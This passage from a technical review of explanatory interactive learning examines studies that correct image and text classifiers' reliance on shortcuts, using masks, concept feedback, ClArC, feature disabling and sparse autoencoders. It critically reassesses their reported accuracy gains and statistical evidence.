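| Background in the test images | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Original agar | 99 | 95 |
| Average of the training backgrounds | 81 | 87 |
| Average of the whole training images | 50 | 82 |

The corrected network did better than the uncorrected one in both edited versions, which is evidence that its behaviour changed as well as its maps. The size of the improvement is much less certain, since it was 6 points with the uniform fill and 32 with the other. A uniform background contains no information about the label, so the uncorrected network's 81% with that fill must come from the leaf. Its drop to 50%, the level of guessing, with the other fill may therefore be mostly due to the unfamiliar background. The corrected network also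 lost 8 and 13 points, either because it still used the agar or because the edited images were unfamiliar to it too. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that such edits can change accuracy for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. The same caution applies to the later leaf experiments by Heo and colleagues, which also replaced backgrounds with an average colour.

All the samples came from one experiment, and no test used leaves from another laboratory. The infected plants had spent 48 hours in plastic bags at full humidity, while the healthy discs came from untreated plants. If the humidity left traces in the leaves, those traces would also predict the label, and a background mask could not exclude them.

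### Photographs of men and women

In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) tested XIL on a social bias. Gender classifiers often rely on objects, surroundings and clothing. The researchers selected 1,830 photographs of single people from MS COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and the first author labelled half of them male and half female. They simulated the feedback using the outlines of people included in MS COCO, treating everything outside the person as irrelevant.

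They tried six pretrained convolutional networks and corrected EfficientNet-B0, one of the best two, in 22 ways. In each round a program picked five photographs, either ones the network was unsure about or ones it classified correctly with more than 90% confidence. CAIPI added one, three or five copies of each photograph to the training data, with the colours distorted outside the person. RRR penalised reliance on the background, and a hybrid did both. The explanations came from GradCAM or from bounded logit attention (BLA), a module that is trained as part of the network and selects which late features the network uses. The table shows some of the results. Dice measures the overlap between the explanation and the person.

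| Training | Photographs chosen | Copies | Dice | Accuracy (%) | Women's share of errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | – | – | 0.316 | 74.6 | 53.8 |
| CAIPI | Uncertain | 1 | 0.343 | 75.4 | 52.8 |
| CAIPI | Confident | 5 | 0.502 | 66.1 | 52.0 |
| RRR with BLA | Confident | – | 0.356 | 72.4 | 53.0 |
| Hybrid with GradCAM | Confident | 1 | 0.487 | 73.3 | 52.9 |
| Hybrid with BLA | Confident | 1 | 0.463 | 74.9 | 53.2 |

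The network with the best overlap was 8.5 points less accurate than the uncorrected one. CAIPI does not train on GradCAM maps, so its higher overlap is not simply overfitting to the explainer. The network probably relied less on the background. But the test photographs have their usual backgrounds, which may help to predict the label, so the lower accuracy could reflect a successful correction, damage from the distorted copies, or both. Testing on photographs with the backgrounds of men and women exchanged would help to distinguish these explanations. The hybrid results suggest that overlap can increase without a large loss of accuracy. RRR alone barely changed the overlap, which ranged from 0.301 to 0.356.

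Most of the accuracy differences are too small to interpret. With the stated 257 test photographs, the standard error of the baseline's accuracy is about 2.7 points, and 15 of the 22 corrected networks are within two standard errors of the baseline. The gain from 74.6% to 75.4% is about two more photographs classified correctly. The test set may have had only 118 photographs, because the stated training, validation and test sets add up to 1,712, which is 118 short of the total, and the accuracies of the baseline and all six CAIPI networks are exact multiples of 1/118. In that case, the standard error would be 4.0 points and the gain would be one photograph.

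Satriani and colleagues also conclude that the corrections made errors more balanced between men and women. In the network with the best overlap, women's share of the errors fell from 53.8% to 52.0%. With about 65 errors in the baseline, the standard error of this share is about 6 percentage points, so the change could easily be due to chance. The share can also become more equal while both groups fare worse. If the test set was half male and half female, the error rate rose from about 23% to 33% for men and from 27% to 35% for women.

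The person masks include clothing, so this feedback cannot remove a bias based on clothes. Satriani and colleagues expect such bias to remain. The labels may reinforce it, because the first author judged gender from the photographs and left out those where it was unclear.

In all 11 direct comparisons, correcting photographs the model had classified confidently gave explanations with higher overlap than correcting those it was uncertain about. This supports the earlier argument that choosing uncertain cases, as active learning usually does, is a poor way to find shortcuts. The results for accuracy were mixed. Correcting confident predictions worked better with RRR and the hybrid, and correcting uncertain ones worked better with CAIPI.

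The experiment used photographs from a single collection and relied on exact outlines, which a real user would rarely supply. Moazen and colleagues replace complete masks with a few guiding points, which would take less work to supply. But their expert was also simulated, and real experts may place points less reliably than a program.

### Chest X-rays with radiologists' boxes

Medical datasets sometimes include annotations by specialists, which can replace simulated feedback. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, used 15,000 chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around 14 kinds of abnormality. One X-ray can show several abnormalities, so a single mask for the whole image could reward a network for locating one disease while predicting another. Faruqui and Dubey therefore compute a separate GradCAM map for each abnormality present and penalise the share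 of its strongest attribution that falls outside the boxes for that abnormality. They don't reward a map for filling a box, because a box also contains healthy tissue.

The table compares ordinary training with the strongest correction tested. Mean average precision measures how well a network ranks images with an abnormality above those without it, averaged over the 14 kinds of abnormality. ViT and Swin are transformers.

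| Network | Attribution inside the boxes (%) | Mean average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 14.0 → 62.5 | 63.5 → 66.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 5.2 → 55.1 | 50.6 → 57.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | 6.0 → 40.3 | 53.9 → 53.5 |
| Swin-B | 9.5 → 57.0 | 62.1 → 66.6 |

The maps changed far more than the predictions. Faruqui and Dubey caution that the same explainer provides both the training signal and the score, so higher overlap is not direct evidence that the networks rely on the marked regions. Three of the four networks also became more accurate by this measure, but the researchers trained each configuration only once. Training and test images came from the same dataset, so the gains do not show whether the networks had dropped a shortcut that would fail elsewhere.

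The correction also does not apply to healthy patients, whose X-rays have no box to compare with a map. Of the 1,500 test images, 1,060 show none of the 14 abnormalities. If one hospital's marker appeared mainly on X-rays of healthy patients, a network could use it to rule out disease, as networks could with the coloured patches on skin photographs. The explanation loss would not penalise this, because GradCAM keeps only evidence in favour of a disease.

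Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, used coarser feedback: outlines of the whole lungs produced by a segmentation program. They trained a second network to distinguish these outlines from the classifier's attribution maps, and trained the classifier to make its maps indistinguishable from the outlines. They report better focus on the lungs and greater robustness on one public collection. However, disease often affects only part of a lung, and a map that resembles the whole outline does not identify that part. One of their measures, framing sensitivity, is the amount of attribution outside the lungs. Training acted directly on the attribution maps, so this measure does not show whether predictions still change with the surroundings, which is the problem they set out to solve.

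### Images from another source

A test on images from another source can reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut differs between the two sources. Giugliano and Sannino (2026), in *Regularization via gradient attribution for multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation*, ran such a test with networks that outline lesions in brain scans. They added one penalty for low attribution on lesions the network missed and another for high attribution on healthy tissue it wrongly marked. Overlap with the experts' outlines improved for all three network designs on two public datasets. For a network trained on one dataset and tested without retraining on the 30 patients in the other, the penalties raised Dice overlap from 0.520 to 0.556.

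The gain is small, but unlike in most classification studies, the extra information in a mask cannot explain it. The experts' outlines are already the labels in this task, so the networks with and without the penalties received the same human information. However, both penalties act where the network makes mistakes, so the gain could come from giving those mistakes more weight. Tversky loss, a common alternative in this field, can also give missed lesions more weight, without using attribution. Comparing it with the penalties at equal weight would show whether attribution adds anything.

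In *Divisive Decisions*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) trained classifiers using maps of the regions that people considered important, then tested them on images from sources absent from training. In one task, networks trained on about 1,800 images to detect computer-generated faces, then classified 700,000 others. The real faces came from new collections, and five of the six image generators were new. The existing method trains a network to match its attribution map for the correct class to the human map. Piland and colleagues argue that a two-class decision depends on the difference between the two classes' scores, so they also tried matching the difference between the two classes' attribution maps to the human map.

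This change raised AUC on the new faces from 0.602 to 0.651, averaged over ten runs. It did not help detect unfamiliar attacks on iris scanners (0.786 before, 0.770 after) and slightly lowered AUC on chest X-rays from the same source as the training images (0.866 before, 0.857 after). Every network in this comparison used human maps, so the results show which form of guidance transferred better, but not how much guidance helped compared with training on labels alone.

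In *Improving Clinical Generalization of Pressure Ulcer Stage Classification Through Saliency-Guided Data Augmentation*, Choi, Rhee and colleagues (2025) trained a network on about 1,300 photographs to locate pressure ulcers and grade their severity. They then examined its attribution maps and asked hospital staff what kinds of images it failed on. Based on what they learned, they hand-painted white specks and strokes on and around the wounds in copies of 296 training images, to imitate ointment residue and the edges of gauze and tape. The copies kept their labels, so they work much like counterexamples, although the paint adds a distraction instead of altering a known shortcut.

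After further training on these images, the model's accuracy on 38 newly taken hospital photographs rose from 75% to 89%. But its mean average precision on the researchers' own validation images fell from 0.96 to 0.85, perhaps partly because these included some of the painted images.

The gain on the new photographs is only about five images. These photographs may also come from the same hospital as the training data, since Choi and colleagues collected the training images at Daejeon Eulji University Hospital and deployed the system at Eulji University Hospital. The second phase also gave the network extra training. A fair control would train for equally long on images with the same paint in random places, to show whether the maps and the staff's advice contributed anything beyond extra training and noise.

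## Corrections to concepts, internal features and language models

A feedback mask cannot separate two properties of the same object, as the example of the tinted garments showed. Marking a digit's pixels as relevant lets the model use both the digit's shape and its colour, and marking them as irrelevant forbids it from using either.

Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, illustrate the problem using ColorMNIST, a dataset in which each digit has its own colour in the training images but not in the test images. A small convolutional network reached 100% accuracy in training and 23% in testing. It classified a 0 that had the colour of the training 9s as a 9, but the GradCAM map highlighted the 0, so a person looking at the map would find nothing to correct. Stammer and colleagues note that a network trained with Rieger and colleagues' penalty on single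 pixels reached only 31% accuracy on test images with inverted colours.

### Feedback on named concepts

Stammer and colleagues split the model into two modules. A concept module turns the image into a table with a row for each object and columns for its shape, size, material, colour and position. A reasoning module then predicts the class from the table. The explainer, Integrated Gradients, scores table entries instead of pixels, so it can show that the model relied on the entry "grey" in the row for a large cube. The person marks entries as relevant or irrelevant, and training treats these marks as it would a mask. A single rule such as "never use grey" can apply to every object in every image.

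They tested this on CLEVR-Hans3, a set of computer-generated scenes in three classes:

- Scenes in the first class contain a large cube and a large cylinder. In training, the large cube is always grey.
- Scenes in the second class contain a small sphere and a small metal cube. In training, the small sphere is always metal.
- Scenes in the third class contain a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere, with no shortcut.

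In the test images, the large cube has a random colour and the small sphere may be rubber. CLEVR-Hans7 has seven classes, four of which have shortcuts. The researchers simulated the feedback for both kinds of model. The convolutional network received masks of the objects that define each class, and the concept model received the true class rules as table entries. The table shows accuracy (%) averaged over five runs. The shortcuts hold in the validation images but not in the test images.

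| Model and feedback | CLEVR-Hans3, validation | CLEVR-Hans3, test | CLEVR-Hans7, validation | CLEVR-Hans7, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, none | 99.6 | 70.3 | 96.1 | 84.5 |
| Convolutional network, masks | 99.7 | 70.8 | 96.1 | 89.3 |
| Concept model, none | 98.6 | 81.7 | 96.9 | 91.0 |
| Concept model, class rules | 100.0 | 91.3 | 98.8 | 95.0 |

On CLEVR-Hans3, masks moved the attribution maps to the right objects but hardly changed accuracy, while class rules raised it by almost 10 points. On CLEVR-Hans7, masks raised accuracy by 4.8 points and rules by 4.0, although the concept model had less room to improve. Stammer and colleagues concluded that visual feedback fails, which fits the CLEVR-Hans3 results better than the CLEVR-Hans7 results.

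Even without feedback, the concept model was more accurate on the test images than the corrected convolutional network, so part of its advantage did not come from correction. Its concept module had already learned from labelled scenes in the original CLEVR dataset, which gave it information that the convolutional network lacked. The module still made mistakes, and when the researchers replaced its output with the correct tables, the corrected reasoning module was almost perfect on the test images.

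A full class rule also gives the model a lot of help, since anyone who can write it down has already solved the task. Stammer and colleagues tried the more realistic rule "not grey" by itself, with RRR's penalty applied to the table. Accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Because the classes are equally large, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. Stammer and colleagues call the overall gain minor and do not discuss this loss. Without grey as a cue, the model may have assigned more scenes from the other classes to the first one. The size of the loss is uncertain because overall accuracy varied widely between runs, with a spread of 6.5 points.

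### Overriding a concept or changing the model

Stammer and colleagues' model resembles a concept bottleneck model, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues described in 2020. One part of such a model predicts concepts that people have named, and another predicts the label from those concepts alone. A user who notices a wrong concept value can overwrite it, and the model then recalculates the label. This changes the prediction for that image but not the model's parameters, so the model may make the same mistake on the next image.

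The earlier two-feature example shows why an override is a poor remedy for a shortcut. Let x₁ stand for the right shapes and x₂ for a grey cube, with weights of 0.5 each. For a scene with the right shapes and a blue cube, x₁ is 1, x₂ is −1 and the output is 0. If a user changes x₂ to 1, the model gives the right answer, but only because the blue cube is now recorded as grey. The model had detected the colour correctly, and its error was to give colour any weight. The override leaves that weight unchanged, so the next scene with the right shapes and a blue cube will also give an output of 0.

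A developer can make a lasting change in two ways. If the model predicts a concept incorrectly, the developer can add the corrected value to the concept module's training data. If the model predicts the concept correctly but should not use it, the developer can penalise or remove its influence on the label. Setting the second weight to zero gives an output of 0.5x₁, which has the right sign for every scene. For this second method, someone must identify the irrelevant concept, because general penalties on the weights, like those that Hong and colleagues tested, apply to shortcuts and causes alike.

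Removing a concept works only if the other concepts contain no information about it. A module that gives graded scores might score grey cubes as 0.9 on "cube" and blue ones as 0.8, and the label could then still depend on colour. Stammer and colleagues rounded the scores for shape, size and colour to zero or one, which prevents this. A larger problem is that people have to choose and label the concepts before training, and they may not have thought of the shortcut.

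### Removing a shortcut's direction inside a network

The layers of an ordinary trained network may represent concepts as directions, even though the network has no list of named concepts. For each image, a layer produces a list of numbers called activations, and adding a concept to the image tends to shift them in a consistent direction. To estimate this direction, researchers train a linear classifier to distinguish the activations of images with the concept from those of images without it. The classifier's weights form a concept activation vector. The same vector is used for all images, and it can represent a shortcut that has no specific location, such as a tint.

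Class artifact compensation (ClArC) is a family of methods that use such a vector, h, to correct a network. Two of them change the activations a at one layer:

a′ = a + γh

Projective ClArC applies this change whenever the network makes a prediction. It chooses γ so that the activation along h equals the average for images without the shortcut, and needs no further training. Augmentive ClArC fine-tunes the network while setting the activation along h to the average for images with the shortcut. Every image then seems to contain the shortcut, which therefore no longer helps to predict the label. The third method, RR-ClArC, applies the RRR-like penalty on sensitivity to an internal direction, here h.

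All three depend on the direction being right. Suppose the activations are x₁ and x₂ from the two-feature example, and both equal the label in every training image. Images with the shortcut have activations (1, 1), and images without it have (−1, −1). The direction that separates them is (1, 1), which includes both the true feature and the shortcut. Projective ClArC would move every image to the average for images without the shortcut, and with weights of 0.5 each, every output would become −1. Finding the right direction, (0, 1), requires images in which the shortcut and the true feature have different values, such as images of the same class with and without the shortcut.

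Real networks have subtler versions of this problem. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) warn that a network may represent a shortcut and a valid feature together. In skin photographs, for example, the colours that indicate a dangerous lesion may share a representation with natural variation in skin tone. Pahde and colleagues also note that unrelated patterns in the data can distort a direction taken from a linear classifier. They recommend estimating the direction with the Pattern-CAV, which does not aim to separate examples with and without the concept as well as possible.

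Estimates of how much a network relies on a concept can also vary with the images used. *ICON decomposition* (2026) compares several ways of making these estimates. With the classic concept vectors, the estimated importance of a timestamp ranged from 0.5% to 11% across similar sets of images, while with the paper's own method it stayed below 1%. Someone who relied on one such estimate could try to correct a problem that did not exist.

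Finding a direction takes some human work, though less than drawing masks. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues calculate a first direction from a few images that contain the shortcut. They rank the remaining images by their activation along it, and a person checks the labels of the top-ranked ones. The corrected labels give a better direction, and the process repeats. They can also use the direction to produce masks automatically, by finding the pixels that contribute most to the activation along it.

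### A comparison on skin photographs

In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) compared two ClArC methods with RRR and CDEP. They trained three convolutional networks to classify skin lesions, adding a line of text to some training images of one class as a shortcut. They then fine-tuned only the last dense layers for 10 passes over the data, using masks they had generated from the shortcut's direction. The table gives results for two of the networks. Attribution is the share of each attribution map that falls on the text.

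| Correction | ResNet-18: accuracy, text in every image (%) | ResNet-18: accuracy, original images (%) | ResNet-18: attribution on text (%) | EfficientNet-B0: accuracy, text in every image (%) | EfficientNet-B0: accuracy, original images (%) | EfficientNet-B0: attribution on text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 89.5 | 37.6 | 30.2 | 90.8 | 63.9 |
| RRR | 75.7 | 84.8 | 16.9 | 65.9 | 89.8 | 24.6 |
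| CDEP | 59.4 | 87.9 | 22.2 | – | – | – |
| Projective ClArC | 34.4 | 89.1 | 33.6 | 29.8 | 90.5 | 62.5 |
| Augmentive ClArC | 45.3 | 88.9 | 38.4 | 79.4 | 87.3 | 65.6 |

Augmentive ClArC raised EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on images with the text by 49 points, the largest gain in the comparison, but the share of attribution on the text also rose slightly. Someone judging the correction by its attribution maps would have rejected it. Pahde and colleagues suggest that the method encourages the network to develop other strategies without directly penalising attention to the text. Projective ClArC changed almost nothing. They do not explain why, but one direction at one layer may have captured only part of the signal.

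The corrections that worked best also lowered accuracy on the original images, by 4.7 points with RRR on ResNet-18 and by 3.5 points with augmentive ClArC on EfficientNet-B0. They may have damaged features that the networks needed. Some of the drop may also come from losing the shortcut, if the original test images of one class contained the text too. Results for the uncorrected ResNet-18 weakly suggest that they did, since its accuracy on original images was 89.5% in this experiment and 83.3% in a parallel one without the added text.

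The third network, VGG-16, was hard to correct. Its accuracy on images with the text was 19.1%, and only RRR improved it much, to 32.4%. Pahde and colleagues conclude that the signal was too strong for fine-tuning the last layers to overcome. All gains were small for the coloured patches, a natural shortcut. On ResNet-18, the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 68.2 to between 69.2 and 71.5 on images with a patch pasted in.

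Pahde and colleagues also used RRR to correct VGG-16 for skin markings, patches and rulers in turn, keeping the earlier penalties so that the network would not relearn a shortcut. The share of attribution on patches fell from 45.5% to 15.7%, but F1 on images with patches rose only from 59.7 to 63.4, compared with 73.9 on the original images. Full recovery may be impossible because a pasted patch can cover part of the lesion.

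This comparison did not include RR-ClArC. Like projective ClArC, RR-ClArC needs labels for which images contain the shortcut. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* labelled images automatically by grouping them by their attribution maps. This worked less well when the features were complex or when very few images broke the link between shortcut and class. Developers also need those few images to estimate a clean direction and to choose between corrected models.

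### Switching off features in text classifiers

Text classifiers have shortcuts too, such as words that happen to accompany a label. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, let people correct a classifier by disabling its internal features. Their convolutional networks had 30 features, each responding to short phrases. Ten crowdworkers looked at a word cloud of the phrases that most activated each feature and said which class, if any, the cloud suited. If the majority disagreed with how the network used the feature, the researchers permanently disabled it and retrained the final layer on the original data.

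The classifiers that distinguished Christian texts from atheist ones improved most. They were trained on newsgroup posts, in which the names of frequent writers predicted the label. The workers' answers disabled 14 of the 30 features on average. F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on the newsgroups but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same subjects. This is what one would expect when a classifier stops using a shortcut.

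Disabling features had mixed effects on gender bias. On a task of telling surgeons from nurses by their biographies, the researchers measured how much error rates differed between genders, with zero meaning no difference. Correction reduced this measure from 0.250 to 0.163 for false positives and from 0.338 to 0.149 for false negatives. On a task of detecting abusive language, the workers' corrections increased the bias. Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and the workers left these on because they were relevant to abuse. When one annotator disabled every feature that involved gendered words, 18 of 30 on average, bias fell on most measures, but F1 also fell, by 4% on the original dataset and 1% on another.

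A feature that mixes useful and harmful patterns is therefore a problem for this method, just as an object with both shape and colour is for a mask. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also note that the work grows with the number of features. BERT-base, a language model from 2018, has 768 features before its final layer. The researchers' word clouds worked less well for recurrent networks, another type of model used for text.

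### Explanation penalties on words

Other researchers applied explanation losses to text, using words that people highlighted as justifying a label. In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) studied whether this helps on data unlike the training data. They fine-tuned BigBird-Base, a small language model, to judge whether short film reviews were positive, and rewarded it for attributing its predictions to the highlighted words. They then tested it on longer film reviews and on product and restaurant reviews.

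No version was significantly better than ordinary training on the short reviews. But with a gradient-based explainer and one form of the loss, accuracy rose from 90.7% to 92.0% on products, from 92.1% to 94.6% on restaurants and from 89.8% to 95.5% on long film reviews. Replacing the highlights with a general list of sentiment words worked about as well, at 95.8% on the long reviews. Using one list for the whole task, like the rule "not grey", saves people from annotating every example.

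The second task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The best version raised F1 on an unfamiliar dataset from 46.2 to 55.3. It also raised accuracy from 43.7% to 52.8% on sentences that researchers had edited to change the right answer. But the share of cases in which the model was right about both the original and all its edited versions stayed at about 16%, so the model still did not handle the edits consistently.

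These averages come from three runs each, and on the long film reviews the ordinary model's accuracy had a spread of 6.8 points. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, repeated part of the experiment with the same language model and training data but 15 runs. With the gradient-based explainer, the gain in F1 on long film reviews shrank to 0.1 points (from 91.0 to 91.1). With an explainer based on attention, the weights a language model uses to combine information from different words, the gain was 2.1 points. Much of this gain came from having fewer bad runs.

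Ferreira and colleagues also tested whether the corrected models relied more on the highlighted words. They trained with one explainer and measured plausibility with others, including DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the whole network. They balanced the explanation loss against accuracy in the usual way for one set of models and forced the explanation loss close to its minimum for another. Plausibility in the table is an AUC multiplied by 100, measured on the short reviews.

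| Explainer used in training | Plausibility, last-layer attention | Plausibility, DecompX | F1, short film reviews | F1, long film reviews | F1, restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 |
| Last-layer attention, balanced | 78.6 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| Last-layer attention, forced | 87.6 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 |
| Attention across layers, balanced | 37.0 | 57.4 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 |
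| Attention across layers, forced | 63.2 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 |
| Gradient times input, forced | 63.9 | 64.8 | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 |

Training on last-layer attention more than doubled plausibility when last-layer attention was also the explainer, but left it unchanged under DecompX. The model could satisfy the loss in its last layer while its earlier layers kept using other words. Image networks overfit to the explainer in the same way, but here it is clearer where the unwanted computation goes. Training on attention across layers leaves less room for this. Forcing the cross-layer loss down changed the maps under every explainer, but F1 then fell on all the datasets.

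The small gains of the balanced models therefore probably did not come from greater reliance on the words people had highlighted. Ferreira and colleagues found that plausibility did not predict which models would do well on unfamiliar data either. Forcing a model to rely on the highlights may do harm partly because they leave out words a reader needs. In "not a good film", for example, someone might highlight only "good". All these results concern one model and one task.

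In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained the attention of four language models with 110 to 160 million parameters to match highlighted words in six datasets. The effect depended on the task and the model. BERT got better at recognising arguments on topics absent from its training data, but the other models did not consistently improve. Kamp and colleagues found no relationship between how much the highlights helped and whether they were enough by themselves to support the right prediction, though they had expected sufficient highlights to help most.

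### Removing features found with sparse autoencoders

FIND's problem with mixed features is worse in language models, where a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It rewrites a layer's activations x as a sum of many possible features, only a few of which are active at a time:

x = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how active it is, b is a constant, and ε is what the autoencoder fails to capture. Setting fᵢ to zero removes the feature from the model's computation on every input. Unlike a concept bottleneck, this method needs no list of concepts in advance, because people interpret the features after training.

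Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used this to correct a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. They trained it to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman. Gender and profession therefore predicted the label equally well, as the two features do in the worked example. The method, called SHIFT, has four steps:

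1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's accuracy, and keep those with a large effect. This gave 67 features.
2. Have a person inspect each one, by looking at texts that activate it and words that it makes more or less likely.
3. Set the features judged irrelevant to zero.
4. If desired, train the classifier further on the original data with those features still off.

The researchers judged the features themselves and found 55 of the 67 irrelevant. They tested the classifier on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column in the table shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

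| Classifier | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 ordinary units chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

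With further training, SHIFT came close to matching a classifier trained on balanced data, although its training examples still linked gender perfectly to profession. The test set breaks that link, so this is strong evidence that the classifier's behaviour changed. The comparison with ordinary units shows that the autoencoder mattered. Marks and colleagues could interpret almost none of those units, so they used gender labels instead of human judgement to choose which ones to remove, and the result was still much worse.

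The evidence for the quality of the human judgements is weaker. Marks and colleagues call the judgements highly informative because SHIFT matched the version that used gender labels to choose 55 features. But any two selections of 55 features from the same 67 share at least 43, and a random selection would share 45 with the human one on average, so the two versions had to be similar. SHIFT's worst-group accuracy was 76.0%, compared with 62.9% for the version that used labels, which suggests that the choice of the 12 remaining features did matter. Removing 55 features at random would test this directly. The judges had also built the dataset and knew that gender was the shortcut, so the experiment does not show that people would recognise a shortcut they were not looking for.

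Most follow-up studies of SHIFT have replaced the person who judges the features with an automatic method. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reran SHIFT with autoencoders specialised for rare concepts and reached 88.5% on the worst group, compared with 76.0% for a general autoencoder. It used labels from the balanced set to choose the features, which someone facing an unknown shortcut would not have. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) applied SHIFT to Gemma-2-2B, a much larger model, with a language model as the judge. Removing features again improved a biased classifier. Scores before and after the judge's filtering correlated at 0.81, so the judge only had a limited effect on which autoencoders did well. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) used a different method to find the influential features and reports results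 comparable to SHIFT's.

Removing a few features may not be enough when a model spreads its evidence over many. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight features of an image classifier one at a time, across the whole image, and the predicted class never changed. This fits with SHIFT's need to remove 55 features together. If switching off one suspicious feature has no effect, the concept behind it may therefore still matter. The shortcut may also lie in the variance that the autoencoder fails to capture, which no one can inspect and which ranges from 1% to 15% in Pythia-70M.

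### Removing concepts while a model learns

Concept ablation fine-tuning, a method from 2025, removes unwanted directions from a language model's activations during fine-tuning to prevent the model from learning to rely on the concepts they represent. SHIFT instead removes features from a classifier that already relies on them.

In the two-feature example, the result depends on whether the model has already learned the shortcut when training starts to hold x₂ at zero. With x₂ at zero, the output is w₁x₁, so w₁ has to reach 1 for the model to fit the labels, while w₂ doesn't affect the output and keeps its starting value. If w₂ started at zero, the finished model has weights (1, 0) and ignores the shortcut even when x₂ returns. If the model had already learned a w₂ of 0.5, the finished weights are (1, 0.5), and the shortcut still influences the output, though it can no longer outweigh the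 true feature. Keeping the feature off permanently, as SHIFT does, avoids this but also removes the concept from tasks where the model may need it. That hardly matters for a classifier of professions, but a general assistant without a concept of gender would make mistakes in ordinary sentences.

A large language model's written reasoning is also a kind of explanation, and a person can correct it in words. Like overriding a concept, this correction can change later answers in the conversation but leaves the parameters unchanged, so it has no effect in a new conversation that does not include it. A lasting change requires training on the corrected reasoning, and this may work poorly if the original written reasoning did not produce the answer.

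Training on written reasons does not reliably improve answers, even when nobody is trying to remove a shortcut. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that adding them to the training data sometimes lowered a language model's performance and sometimes made the model more reliable, depending on the difficulty of the task. They did not study people correcting a model's own reasoning. FIND and SHIFT combined human judgements of a model's features with tests on data where the shortcut fails, but FIND used a network with only 30 features and SHIFT used a language model with only 70 million parameters. Their success is not evidence that a person can find and remove a shortcut in a model thousands of times larger, where there are far more features to inspect and the behaviour to test is much broader than a choice between two professions.

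## Studies with human correctors

In most of the experiments described so far, a program rather than a person supplied the feedback, usually as exact masks. They therefore tested only the last step of the XIL loop, in which training uses the correction, and could not show whether a person would notice an error in an explanation and mark it accurately. Teso and Kersting also simulated their corrections and assumed they were correct and complete. They acknowledge that real corrections may be incomplete or noisy, especially from non-experts, and suggest giving the resulting counterexamples less weight.

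Some experiments used feedback from people, but those people were rarely responding to explanations of single predictions. The people whose attention records trained HINT and the radiologists who drew boxes on chest X-rays were not responding to a model's explanation at all. The plant biologist looked at attribution maps but gave a single rule for all leaves. FIND's crowdworkers and SHIFT's own researchers judged a model's internal features.

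Studies of people who respond to explanations can measure the person's trust in the model, the quality of their feedback, and the model's behaviour after training on that feedback. These outcomes do not reliably predict one another. Someone may trust a model more after a correction that changed nothing, and in earlier experiments even exact masks often failed to remove a shortcut. Of the main studies below, only the oldest updated a real model with its participants' feedback.

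### Correcting an email classifier

That study, from 2015, tested EluciDebug, the email sorter that preceded XIL. Its developers recruited 77 people who had taken at most an introductory programming course. Each had 30 minutes to make a classifier as accurate as possible at telling hockey messages from baseball messages. The classifier started with ten labelled messages, 1,185 unlabelled ones and a list of ten words to use as evidence. The 37 people in the control group could only label messages. The other 40 could also see how much each word counted, change the words' weights, and add or remove words.

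| Average per participant | Labels only | Labels and word feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Words added | – | 34.5 |
| Words removed | – | 8.2 |
| Weights changed | – | 18.3 |
| F1 with the short word list | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 with all words, using labels only | 0.94 | 0.87 |

With the short word list, the participants who could correct words built better classifiers than the control group, and each of their actions raised F1 about twice as much. The developers then retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages, ignoring the word feedback. The control group's classifiers now reached an F1 of 0.94, the best result in the study, because these participants had labelled almost four times as many messages. The other group's classifiers reached 0.87, slightly higher than with the word corrections. For accuracy alone on this task, half an hour of labelling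 therefore produced better results than half an hour of labelling and correcting words.

More labels help most when the test data resemble the training data. The developers did not plant a shortcut or test the classifiers on messages where a shortcut would fail, so the study does not cover the case XIL is mainly meant for.

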